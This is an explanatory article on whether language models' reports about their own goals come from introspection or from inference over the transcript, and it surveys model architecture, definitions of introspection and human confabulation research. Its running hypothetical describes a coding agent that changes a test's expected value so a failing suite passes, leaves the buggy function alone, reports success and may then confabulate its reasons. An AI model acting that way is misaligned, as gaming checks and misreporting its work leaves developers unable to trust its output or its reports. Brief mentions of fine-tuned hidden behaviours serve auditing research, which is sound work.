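# Introspection or inference: how language models arrive at reports about their own goals

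## Where can a model's answer about its own goals come from?

Large language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are programs that continue text. People often ask them why they gave a certain answer, what they were trying to achieve, or whether they have aims they have not mentioned. A self-report is a statement a model makes about its own goals, reasons, knowledge or internal states. Developers and auditors would like to treat self-reports as evidence of how a model will behave, but how strong that evidence is depends on how the model arrived at the statement. A model can arrive at the same statement by drawing on something inside itself that shaped its behaviour, or by reading back over the conversation and working out a plausible goal, as an outsider could.

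In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run commands, to get a failing test suite to pass before a release. One test expects a discounted price of 90, but the function it tests returns 100. The agent reads both files, changes the 90 in the test to 100, leaves the function unchanged and reports that every test passes. A developer notices the edit and asks what the agent was trying to do. The agent replies that it was trying to get the suite to pass and thought the expected value was out of date. That answer might be true, and a human colleague might have given the same one.

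### How a model produces text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens available to it at a given moment are its context. For the coding agent, these include the company's instructions, the contents of the files, the output of each command and the agent's own earlier replies. All of this text together is the transcript. Anthropic, which develops Claude, compares the context to a "working memory", as opposed to the much larger body of text the model learned from in training.

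A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, a very large set of numbers that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer uses the weights to compute new numbers from the old ones. These intermediate numbers, called activations, do not appear in the text. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token that could come next. The software then either takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random in proportion to the scores, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. The software adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the process.

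Tokens influence one another through a step called attention. In each layer, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) lays out, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query *q* with the key *k* of each token so far, converts the comparisons into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values *v* in those proportions:

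output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the key. The model needs the keys and values of past tokens at every later step, so to save time the software stores them, for all layers, in the key-value cache. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the work per new token grows in proportion to the length of the text with the cache, and in proportion to the square of the length without it.

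*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states as a formal proposition that later tokens leave the internal states of earlier tokens unchanged. When the developer's question arrives, its tokens can therefore attend to the cached keys and values that the model computed while reading the failing test and writing the edit. The model could use these earlier states to report on its goals, but the architecture does not determine whether a given answer draws on them.

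### What a later question can reach

If the weights are fixed and nobody alters the activations, the tokens processed so far determine the model's internal state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes generation as a chain from token history to model state, token scores, token selection, and the next token. If an engineer deleted the agent's cache and ran the same tokens through the same model again, the model would rebuild the same cache, apart from small rounding differences, so the agent has no memory that can't be recomputed from the text.

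Not everything in the state can be read from the text. The text determines the state only for a particular set of weights, so a person who reads the transcript cannot compute the activations without the weights, and a different model reading the same transcript would compute different activations.

Shkolnikov illustrates the limits with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 secretly and to reply only "DONE". Several turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. This answer doesn't show that the model had already chosen 7. Suppose the experimenter repeats the game with random sampling switched on only for the final answer. Every run then has the same tokens, and therefore the same internal state, until the final answer. Since the answers can still differ, no run can have held its own secret number beforehand. Shkolnikov calls the error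 of reading a later report as proof of an earlier choice or reason "deferred commitment". The error does not depend on randomness. Even when the software always takes the top-scoring token, the question adds tokens that change the model's state, and the answer comes from that later state.

The same argument applies to research that questions models repeatedly. In an experiment Shkolnikov discusses, Luo and colleagues branched a guessing game at different turns and asked each branch for the secret. The answers drifted as the game went on, which the researchers interpreted as a change in the model's belief. Shkolnikov suggests instead that each question came in a different context and produced a different state. Shkolnikov says this criticism is limited, because a model may strongly favour one number throughout, and other researchers have recovered belief-like information directly from activations.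 But an answer to a later question is only weak evidence of such a preference or belief.

Suppose that, just before the edit, the coding agent's scores gave it a 60 per cent chance of editing the test file and a 40 per cent chance of editing the function. Runs that edit the test and runs that edit the function have identical activations until the random draw between the two options. If the developer asks why the agent chose the test over the function, the agent has no earlier internal difference to cite. An accurate report could still describe the features of the activations that made editing the test likely. But after the draw, the edit is part of the token history, and every later state depends on it, including the one that produces the explanation. That explanation may be a confabulation, a sincere but made-up account of one's reasons.

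The wording of the question also affects the answer. "What were you trying to do?" and "Why did you cheat?" are about the same edit, but they add different tokens to the context and so lead to different internal states.

### Whose weights, whose text

If weights and tokens together determine the state, anyone who can change either can change the information available for a model's self-report. Developers can change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Researchers use fine-tuning to build model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known goal or habit, so that they can check self-reports against the truth. Shkolnikov notes that one such collection, AuditBench, instils hidden behaviours by fine-tuning on synthetic examples. A company could similarly train the coding agent to edit tests whenever someone mentions a deadline.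 The company would then know at least part of the right answer to the developer's question.

The tokens may also come from a source other than the model. Text that the model generated is on-policy, while text attributed to it but taken from another source is off-policy. A common way to produce off-policy text is a prefill, in which someone writes the opening of the model's turn and the model continues as if it had written that opening itself. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the phase in which a model processes its prompt.) The model processes both kinds of text with the same computation, but off-policy text may fit the preceding context less well, because it can include sentences to which the model assigned a very low probability. Studies of self-report differ in which kind of text they use, and *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) classifies them by, among other things,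 whether the reporting model is the one that behaved, whether the behaviour was on-policy, and whether the report concerns an internal state or something visible from outside.

Off-policy text also occurs outside laboratories. Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject a prefilled final turn, according to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation. But routing software may switch models mid-conversation, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* allows for turns written by another company's model. The agent answering the developer might therefore be explaining an edit that a different model made.

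### Four routes to one sentence

The agent could infer its answer from the transcript. The transcript contains an instruction to make the suite pass, a failing test and an edit that makes it pass, so any reader could see the goal. The claim about the out-of-date value requires one more inference, based on a common reason for changing an expected result. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a real case in which a model reports on its own temperature setting by reasoning step by step about the text it has just written. Such inferences can be correct and useful. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Anthropic researchers, gives another example, in which a model can notice from its strange replies in earlier turns that a user has talked it out of its safeguards.

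A second source is a self-description learned in training. The same researchers point out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it the phrase, without inspecting its architecture. Similarly, the coding agent's training may have included many examples of programmers explaining that they changed a test because the expected value was stale, and many descriptions of a careful assistant that alters tests only for good reasons. Its answer could be a stock phrase that fits the occasion, though such a phrase can still be accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice in randomly generated proportions. The models could state those proportions, but Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been repeating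 stored self-knowledge without monitoring the decision as it happened.

In self-simulation, the model runs the same computation again and describes what it would do. Given the failing test and the deadline, the agent finds that it would edit the test because it takes 90 to be an old price. The simulation uses the model's own weights, so it can capture quirks that an outside observer would miss. Singh and colleagues mention work by Binder and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information, a result that self-simulation would explain. The weakness is that the simulation runs later, with the developer's question and the finished edit in the context, so it shows what the agent would do now.

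Finally, the agent could read out an internal state. Suppose that while it was writing the edit, its activations carried the judgement that the 90 was stale, and this judgement helped to produce the edit. The tokens of the answer attend to the keys and values cached from that moment, so the judgement shapes what the agent says. If the activations had instead carried the thought that nobody would check the function, the answer would have been different. There is some evidence that models can do this. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers prefilled Claude Opus 4.1's reply with the out-of-place word "bread". The model said it hadn't meant to write the word, but said it had when the researchers also added a "bread" pattern to its activations from before the reply.

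Everything a language model does runs through its activations, including all four routes. Singh and colleagues give the example of sentiment analysis, where a model that labels a film review as positive is reading out its hidden states, but nobody calls that introspection. The routes differ in which facts the answer depends on, and in principle one could find out which facts matter by changing them one at a time. The table shows what should happen if the agent used only one route.

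| Route | Should change the answer | Should leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | Adding a note to the record that the discount was abolished last month | Giving the same record to another capable model |
| Repeating a learned self-description | Fine-tuning the agent on different descriptions of itself | Replacing this episode with another test edit |
| Self-simulation | Fine-tuning the agent, after the edit, to repair functions instead | Deleting the edit from the record and asking what it would do |
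| Reading out an internal state | Altering the relevant activations at the moment of the edit, with the text untouched | Altering activations that had no part in the edit |

Real answers probably come from a mix of these routes. "I was trying to get the suite to pass" may come straight from the instructions, while the remark about the expected value may be a stock phrase or a readout. The Anthropic researchers warn of such mixtures in their own results. When they added the activation pattern for a concept to a running model, it sometimes detected the change and named the concept correctly, but it also called the sensation "overly intense". They could verify only the detection and the name, so the rest may have been embellishment. Fluency does not help separate the parts, because the model produces all of them by choosing likely next tokens.

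### When earlier reasoning has left the context

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in tokens that the software keeps separate from the visible reply. Suppose that before the edit the coding agent had written: "The function looks wrong, but a fix could break billing. Changing the test is quicker." If those tokens are still in the context when the developer asks, the agent can reread them. If the software has removed them, the model computes its state from a history without them. The activations that drew on the reasoning are lost too. When reasoning drops out of a Claude conversation, the cached prefix changes from that position onward, as Anthropic notes, so the model has to process the later text again, including the edit. The reasoning then affects the model's answer only through the edit and visible text it helped shape. The agent could say in good faith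 that it had thought the value was out of date, and nothing in its context would contradict it.

Developers' documentation shows that systems differ in whether they keep reasoning from earlier turns, and that the defaults have shifted towards keeping it. Claude Opus models from 4.5 onward, Sonnet models from 4.6 onward, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. On older models, such as Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the service strips it when the user sends a new message that is not the result of a tool call, and processes the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there". A developer's question about the agent's motives is such a message, so asking it on those models removes the earlier reasoning, which is the best evidence for answering the question.

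OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6. Earlier models do not see reasoning from previous turns by default, but the GPT-5.6 family does if the reasoning is available. Google's models retain reasoning by default from Gemini 3.5 Flash onward, according to the Korean edition of Google's documentation, *사고 서명* ("Thought signatures"). The older English text, *Thought signatures*, compares the encrypted record of the reasoning to a "save state" without which the model "forgets" its steps. DeepSeek's rule depends on tool use. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the service ignores earlier reasoning if the model called no tool between two user messages, and requires it in all later turns if the model did. A coding agent, which calls tools constantly, would therefore keep its reasoning on DeepSeek's service, while a chatbot answering from memory would not.

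Even where services keep reasoning by default, some of it can be lost. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so if a conversation switches from Fable to Opus, Opus answers without it. Anthropic says Fable can read it again if the conversation switches back. From GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI removes a piece of reasoning if someone has edited the content before it. Google also leaves out reasoning that no longer matches its history, and the request goes through without an error. An auditor who rewrites an earlier message to see whether the agent's explanation changes may therefore delete the reasoning too. OpenAI and Anthropic both return a field that lists what the service dropped, which is worth checking. In long sessions, software may also condense older turns into a summary, so that the agent reads an abridged account of its own edit. Anthropic recommends this when conversations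 approach the context limit.

Retained reasoning creates a different problem, because the person asking usually cannot see it. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a separate model, and OpenAI does not expose the raw text either, so the agent's context can contain sentences the developer never sees. If the agent says that it was worried about breaking the billing code, the developer will not find that worry in the visible record and may conclude that the agent is reporting an internal state, when it may only have reread its earlier reasoning.

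## What would make such an answer introspection?

An agent that rereads its own hidden reasoning may give the developer an accurate account of why it edited the test. Whether that counts as introspection depends on the definition, and researchers have proposed several conflicting ones. The choice matters to an auditor because only some definitions require an introspective report to contain something the auditor could not have got as easily elsewhere.

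Philosophers have traditionally described introspection as a way of learning about your own mental states that nobody else can use. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use hunger as an example. You know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to go by your face, your words or a measurement. This asymmetry is called privileged access. Some doubt that people have much of it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, for example, holds that we know our own minds through the same inferences we apply to others. Definitions of introspection for language models differ in a similar way.

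### An accurate report with a causal link

The least demanding definition comes from Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They consider a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. It doesn't matter whether an outsider could have said the same thing. They call this definition "lightweight" and apply it to two answers from Google's Gemini models.

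In one case, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, the last of which included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan don't consider this answer introspection. Some of the other steps might correspond loosely to real processing, but they think the model was far more likely imitating the way human writers talk about their work.

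The other case is the temperature example from the previous section, in which Gemini had to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love, and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence, the model reasoned about the sentence, and the reasoning led to the answer. They add that the reasoning could also happen in a monologue the user never sees. By this standard, what the coding agent did when it reread its reasoning could also qualify.

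### Can models judge their own temperature?

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer. If the person reads it and says they have a fever, the report is accurate and the fever caused it, but intuitively this isn't introspection. A model that infers its temperature setting from a sentence it wrote does much the same, and an auditor could just as well give the sentence to an external evaluator.

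To see what affects such reports, the researchers repeated the task in June 2025 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for 567 responses per model. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The subject mattered less, although three of the four reported "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

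In a follow-up study, Song and colleagues compared self-reports with the judgements of outsiders. They took the sentences that the models had written at low temperatures (0.5 or below) and high temperatures (1.5 or above). They gave each sentence and a description of its prompt to all four models, including the one that had written it, and asked whether the writer's temperature was high or low. With six low and six high settings, guessing would be right about half the time. Neither the original self-reports nor the later judgements did better than guessing, and models were no more accurate about themselves than about each other.

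The case against the lightweight definition rests mainly on the first study. The definition accepts individual correct answers, so it can accept reports that hardly track the state they describe. Suppose a model writes a crazy sentence at a temperature of 1.8 and reports its temperature as "HIGH". The report seems to qualify because it is correct and the temperature affected the sentence, even though the model would probably have said "HIGH" at 0.1 as well.

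The second study is weaker evidence about privileged access because the models' accuracy was at chance level, which left little knowledge of any kind to compare. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen Gemini Pro 1.0 because its output varied more with temperature than its successor's did, and the newer models' sentences may have contained too few clues to the temperature. Temperature acts after the last layer, so no activation records it directly, but a model could in principle have an advantage over outsiders by detecting that it had scored words in its sentence as unlikely. Nothing in the results suggests that any of the models did this.

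### Definitions that compare the model with an outsider

Song and colleagues propose that introspection is any process that lets an AI learn about its internal states more reliably than a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could, using the same amount of computation or less. The process can make mistakes, as long as the third party would make more. Because the comparison is based on the amount of computation, a model gains no credit for running on better hardware. In a footnote, they add that the value of a single neuron might be too "low level" to count, even if a model had a shortcut to it.

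In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) define introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow, by logic or induction, from one's training data alone. In their more precise version, a model M1 has introspective access to a fact F if M1 reports F correctly when asked and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not.

A model's statement that it is bad at three-digit multiplication is probably not introspective if its training included many corrections of its attempts, because M2 could draw the same conclusion from those corrections. Without them, the statement might be introspective. The definition doesn't specify how M1 arrives at the fact, and it covers facts of any kind, including how M1 would respond to a question nobody has asked it yet. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who wrote *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language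 Models*, would rather call that "self-modeling" and keep the word introspection for access to internal states.

### Privileged compared with whom?

Both definitions depend on how much the outsider can see and do, so the same report can be privileged relative to one observer and redundant for another.

Aoki and colleagues say that a model has "strict privileged access" to a quantity if an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it, while the model can, because its internal states encode it. In their experiment, a model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score that the researchers computed from its activations, for instance from how positive the sentence registered internally. A reader of the transcript would see only the same sentence repeated, with a number after each repetition. Four models showed no consistent ability to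 steer the score, and any effects were small. The experiment tested control of internal states, which is harder than reporting them, but it shows how much an experimenter has to remove from the text to leave a reader with no clues.

An observer who can run the model many times can learn much more. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could state how heavily they weighed each feature of a choice, which nobody could have worked out from the conversation containing the report. But as Singh and colleagues point out, an observer could estimate the weights by giving the model enough choices and looking at its decisions, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. The developer in the coding example could likewise run the task fifty times with different prices and file histories to find out when the agent tends to edit tests, without asking it anything.

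Other researchers train the observer. Binder and colleagues train M2 on examples of M1's behaviour. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li of MIT gives M2 the same training and computing resources as M1, along with M1's inputs and outputs. The choice of observer affects whether self-simulation counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues say it satisfies privileged access, because an observer with only the prompt cannot recover the simulated response. Li says it does not, because M2 could run the same simulations of M1. Both conclusions are correct for the observers they assume.

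Finally, an observer may have the model's weights and see its activations. Such an observer can access everything in the model's state, so the model's only remaining advantage is that it may report on that state with less effort or compute. Song and colleagues would still count a report as introspective if a third party needed a resource-intensive probe (a classifier trained to read information from activations) to learn the same thing. Models do sometimes explain their own activations better than other models can. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, since a model already computes in its own internal format and an outsider must first learn to translate it. That seems right as an argument against a special introspective faculty, but self-reports may still be useful to an auditor with limited resources.

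### A state that is about another state

Lindsey's definition has four criteria. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. It must have internality, meaning that the state can't influence the description through text the model has already produced. And it must come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model has internally registered that it is in that state before or while reporting it.

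The internality criterion is awkward because a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers. In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman also assumes that introspection can happen without any output, but became less sure when a reader objected that this rules out too much. Ackerman gives the example of a person who is asked whether they know where a dish is, says "cupboard", hears their own answer and concludes that they must have known, which doesn't look like introspection. Still, Ackerman eventually leaned against making the absence of output part of the definition.

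Lindsey explains the metacognitive criterion with a thought experiment. Researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the next word. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model recognised nothing about itself before producing the word. Lindsey therefore asks models whether they notice an unexpected thought, because a push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations.

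Singh and colleagues reduce the requirements to two. The first, privileged access, requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not reproduce. The second, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a second-order representation, an internal state that represents another internal state of the same system, such as "my answer was a guess". They compare this second requirement to reflection in programming. An ordinary program that applies a discount uses the price stored in its memory. A reflective program can also obtain a description of that stored value, for instance that it is a whole number called "price", and act on the description. Every language model uses its hidden states in the ordinary way, but that does not show whether it also represents them as its own states.

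Accurate reports cannot settle it, as a simple rule demonstrates. Treat the activations at some point as a list of numbers *h*, and measure their overall size, or norm:

‖*h*‖ = √(*h*₁² + *h*₂² + … + *h*ₙ²)

If tampering with a model's activations always raised their norm, ‖*h*‖, then a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm exceeds a threshold would detect tampering reliably, through a direct internal cause. But nothing in the rule represents tampering, just as the bimetallic strip in a thermostat has no concept of heat. The rule is also a problem for Lindsey's yes-or-no questions, because it would pass them.

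Singh and colleagues suggest that stronger evidence would be a representation of "my processing is abnormal" that responds to many kinds of abnormality and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as hedging an answer. The representation should also vary independently of its usual cue, which researchers could test with cases where the norm is high without tampering, or where they tamper without raising the norm. They admit that they have no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the distinction itself may be unclear. If an animal trained to call out when it sees red calls out at an apple, it is hard to say whether it is responding to the apple or to its own experience of red, and there may be no fact that decides the matter.

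### Three cases

Three cases show how the definitions differ: the model that learned in training to call itself a transformer, the model that realises from its own odd replies that a user has manipulated it, and the threshold rule. The table shows whether each report counts as introspection under each definition, assuming all three reports are true.

| Definition | Learned phrase | Odd replies | Threshold rule |
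|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | No, the architecture did not prompt the report | Yes | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | No, M2 would find it in the training data | Depends on whether M2 sees the replies | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No, anyone can look it up | No, a reader could infer it | Depends on whether outsiders can measure the norm |
| Lindsey | No, it lacks grounding | No, it lacks internality | No, it lacks a metacognitive representation |
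| Singh and colleagues | No, it fails both conditions | No, the evidence is in the input | No, it is not second-order |

The learned phrase does not count as introspection under any of the definitions, though it fails the lightweight one only narrowly. The model's architecture did play a part in the report, because its developers knew that it was a transformer and put the phrase in its training data. This is a causal process of a sort, and *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* warns that such deviant routes are easy to invent. Comșa and Shanahan can exclude this one because they also say that the report should be based on the model's internal activity at the time.

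The two versions of Binder and colleagues' definition give different results for the odd replies. The short version counts the report as introspection, because the manipulation happened after training and so does not follow from the training data alone. In the precise version, M2 gets the same question as M1. If that includes the conversation so far, M2 can spot the manipulation too, and the report does not count.

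The threshold rule shows why Song and colleagues have to specify what the third party can do. Someone with only the transcript can't match the rule, but someone with access to the activations can calculate the same norm with the same amount of compute, which removes the advantage. An auditor outside the company would usually have only the transcript, while the company's own researchers would usually have access to the activations.

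### Is there anyone to introspect?

All these definitions assume that a language model is capable of introspection. The philosopher Daria Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that current models are not, even if they have rich internal states, because introspection takes time and requires a subject who lasts through it. Following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, Zakharova points out that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and that different data centres may handle different steps. Derek Parfit thought that a person could persist without any underlying self, through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and intentions with the right kind of cause. In Zakharova's view, a conversation log that the model reads at each step does not form such a chain. On this view, a model's report about its feelings is like a fictional character's diary, which an author can make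 as searching as they like although no character has introspected.

Zakharova's next argument would apply even to a subject that lasted for a single pass through the layers. People can be wrong about whether they are hungry, but someone who feels hunger cannot sensibly ask, in Sydney Shoemaker's words, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" The equivalent question does make sense when a model judges its temperature from a sentence, because another system might have written the sentence. Zakharova compares the model to a person who reads back a muddled paragraph and decides that the writer must have been anxious, a judgement that would be the same whoever had written it. Such a mix-up can actually happen with prefilled text. Zakharova also suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than that of other models, which is essentially the comparison Song and colleagues made.

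Zakharova's last objection is that the lightweight account counts too many systems as introspective. The account draws on the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, for whom a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Many systems monitor and regulate themselves but plainly do not introspect, so Zakharova thinks the account makes the word "introspection" too broad to be useful.

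Functionalists reply that whether a process counts as introspection depends on what it does, whatever kind of subject it belongs to. Comșa and Shanahan are looking for a functional counterpart to human introspection and make no claim about conscious experience. They also anticipated the worry about persistence, which arises because any model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had been there from the start. They therefore asked for the sentence and the report in a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity. They add that human memory also makes mistakes and is influenced by social pressure. Using a single response only partly answers the worry, because producing it still takes many separate steps. But Zakharova's description of the link between steps is also incomplete, because the cached keys and values connect them too, as internal states that help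 cause later ones.

The objection about public text fits the temperature case well, but whether it fits other reports is an empirical matter. In Lindsey's "bread" experiment, Claude's account of the word changed while the text stayed the same, so it cannot have been based on the text alone. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a different reason for doubt, which is that models learn mostly by predicting what other authors wrote, and looking at their own activations would seem to help little with that. Lindsey suggests it could help by letting a model keep track of how expected each word was, which makes later text easier to predict and might also let the model spot a prefill.

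Even a report that does draw on activations can misidentify whose state it describes. A model represents the user and other people in a conversation as well as the assistant it is playing, and Lindsey leaves open how far the model ties particular states to the assistant. If the coding agent told the developer that it had been impatient to finish, it might be reading out a real internal representation of the developer's impatience.

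## How well do people know why they acted?

Several definitions in the previous section compare the speaker with an outsider, a comparison that comes from experiments on people. A psychologist can set up a cause of someone's behaviour, ask the person to explain the behaviour, and check whether the explanation mentions the cause. In the classic studies, it usually did not. Later researchers found that people can do much better, depending on what they are asked about and how.

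### Explanations that leave out the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known example, they posed as consumer researchers in shops and asked passers-by which garment was the best quality. In one study 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and in another 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to pick the rightmost item, and with the stockings they chose it almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

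Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people didn't think of this. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically had the answer within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." When pressed, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Even those answers are doubtful, because some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that didn't help anyone solve the problem, and all of them credited that hint and said the moving cord had played no part.

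In a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, participants took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a placebo that would supposedly cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, which are also usual effects of a shock. These participants tolerated four times as much current as people who could attribute their symptoms only to the shocks. But only three of the twelve said they had connected their symptoms with the pill. A typical participant answered that he had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, participants tended to find it plausible for other people but not for themselves. Twelve unpublished interviews are weak evidence, and the hypothesis about the pill could be wrong. But Nisbett and Wilson point out that the instructions about the pill must have made the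 difference somehow, and participants did not mention them.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by judging what could plausibly have caused it, not by remembering the process that led to it. These judgements rely on theories mostly shared with the people around them. For example, someone who enjoyed a party says it was because they liked the people there, since that is commonly believed to be why people enjoy parties.

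In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then took a word-association test. Learning "ocean-moon" made students more likely to say "Tide" when they had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average rate of target answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Students explained their answers by saying Tide was the best-known detergent or their mother used it, and almost never mentioned the memorised words. But if 10 per cent give the target answer without a cue, about half of those who gave it after a cue would have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation. The experiment shows that the cues influenced the group's answers, but not which students they influenced.

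Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may often have been right to think something else mattered more. They also admit picking situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting which factors would matter.

### The observers who guessed the same

The argument that people lack inside knowledge of why they acted depends on comparing their explanations with those of observers who had no access to their mental processes. Errors alone are not enough, because someone could have access to a process and still describe it badly.

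In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson report, Nisbett and Bellows gave women a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each detail had affected each rating. Because different participants read different versions, the researchers could calculate each detail's actual average effect. Observers who never saw a file answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

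The table shows the correlations, where 1 means that two sets of answers follow the same pattern and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

For liking, sympathy and flexibility, participants' reports of what influenced them closely matched the observers' guesses but had little to do with the actual influences. Participants made the same errors as observers, who had no access to the participants' thinking. This suggests that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories, because participants reading faint or garbled traces of their own thinking should have made different errors. In the word-pair experiment, too, observers' guesses about the cues correlated positively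 with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the cues' real effects. Readers of a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* said that a description of a baby's messy crib had made the passage more moving. Removing the description made no detectable difference, yet people who had read the shorter version also predicted that the description would make the passage more moving.

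Participants and observers also tied on intelligence, where observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. A tie is evidence against inside knowledge when both groups do badly, because such knowledge would have made participants more accurate than observers. But when both groups are almost perfectly accurate, participants have little room to do better. They might have introspected flawlessly or relied on common knowledge about judging intelligence, and the results would look the same. A tie at high accuracy therefore leaves open whether participants had introspective access, but it does show that their reports are accurate, which may be all the person asking needs.

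From this, Nisbett and Wilson drew the general rule that researchers should credit people with awareness of an influence only if their reports are more accurate than those of observers who have a general description of the situation. The observer baseline, the accuracy that an outsider reaches on the same questions, comes from this rule.

A result in which self-reports and observers' guesses are equally inaccurate should also be interpreted carefully, because the task may offer too few clues for anyone to succeed. This may have happened when models judged their temperature settings. The human result is more informative because participants and observers agreed so closely while both were wrong.

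Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour and its circumstances, especially when their internal cues are weak. Bem used the theory to reinterpret a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a dull task and then tell the next person that it was fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid one dollar to say this later rated the task at 1.35 on average, while those paid twenty rated it at −0.05. Festinger argued that lying for so little made people uncomfortable, and that they relieved the discomfort by changing their minds about the task. Bem thought they had reasoned as an onlooker would, concluding that someone who praises a task for a dollar probably means it. When he described the experiment to other people and asked them to guess the ratings, their guesses followed the same pattern, averaging 0.52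 for one dollar and −1.96 for twenty.

Critics objected that Bem's observers, unlike the participants, did not know what the participants had thought before they spoke. But participants may forget what they had thought. In a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards its position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

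### Reasons for choices people did not make

Most of these experiments establish causes only for groups. To be certain that an individual's explanation was wrong, researchers needed cases in which they knew what that person had seen or chosen.

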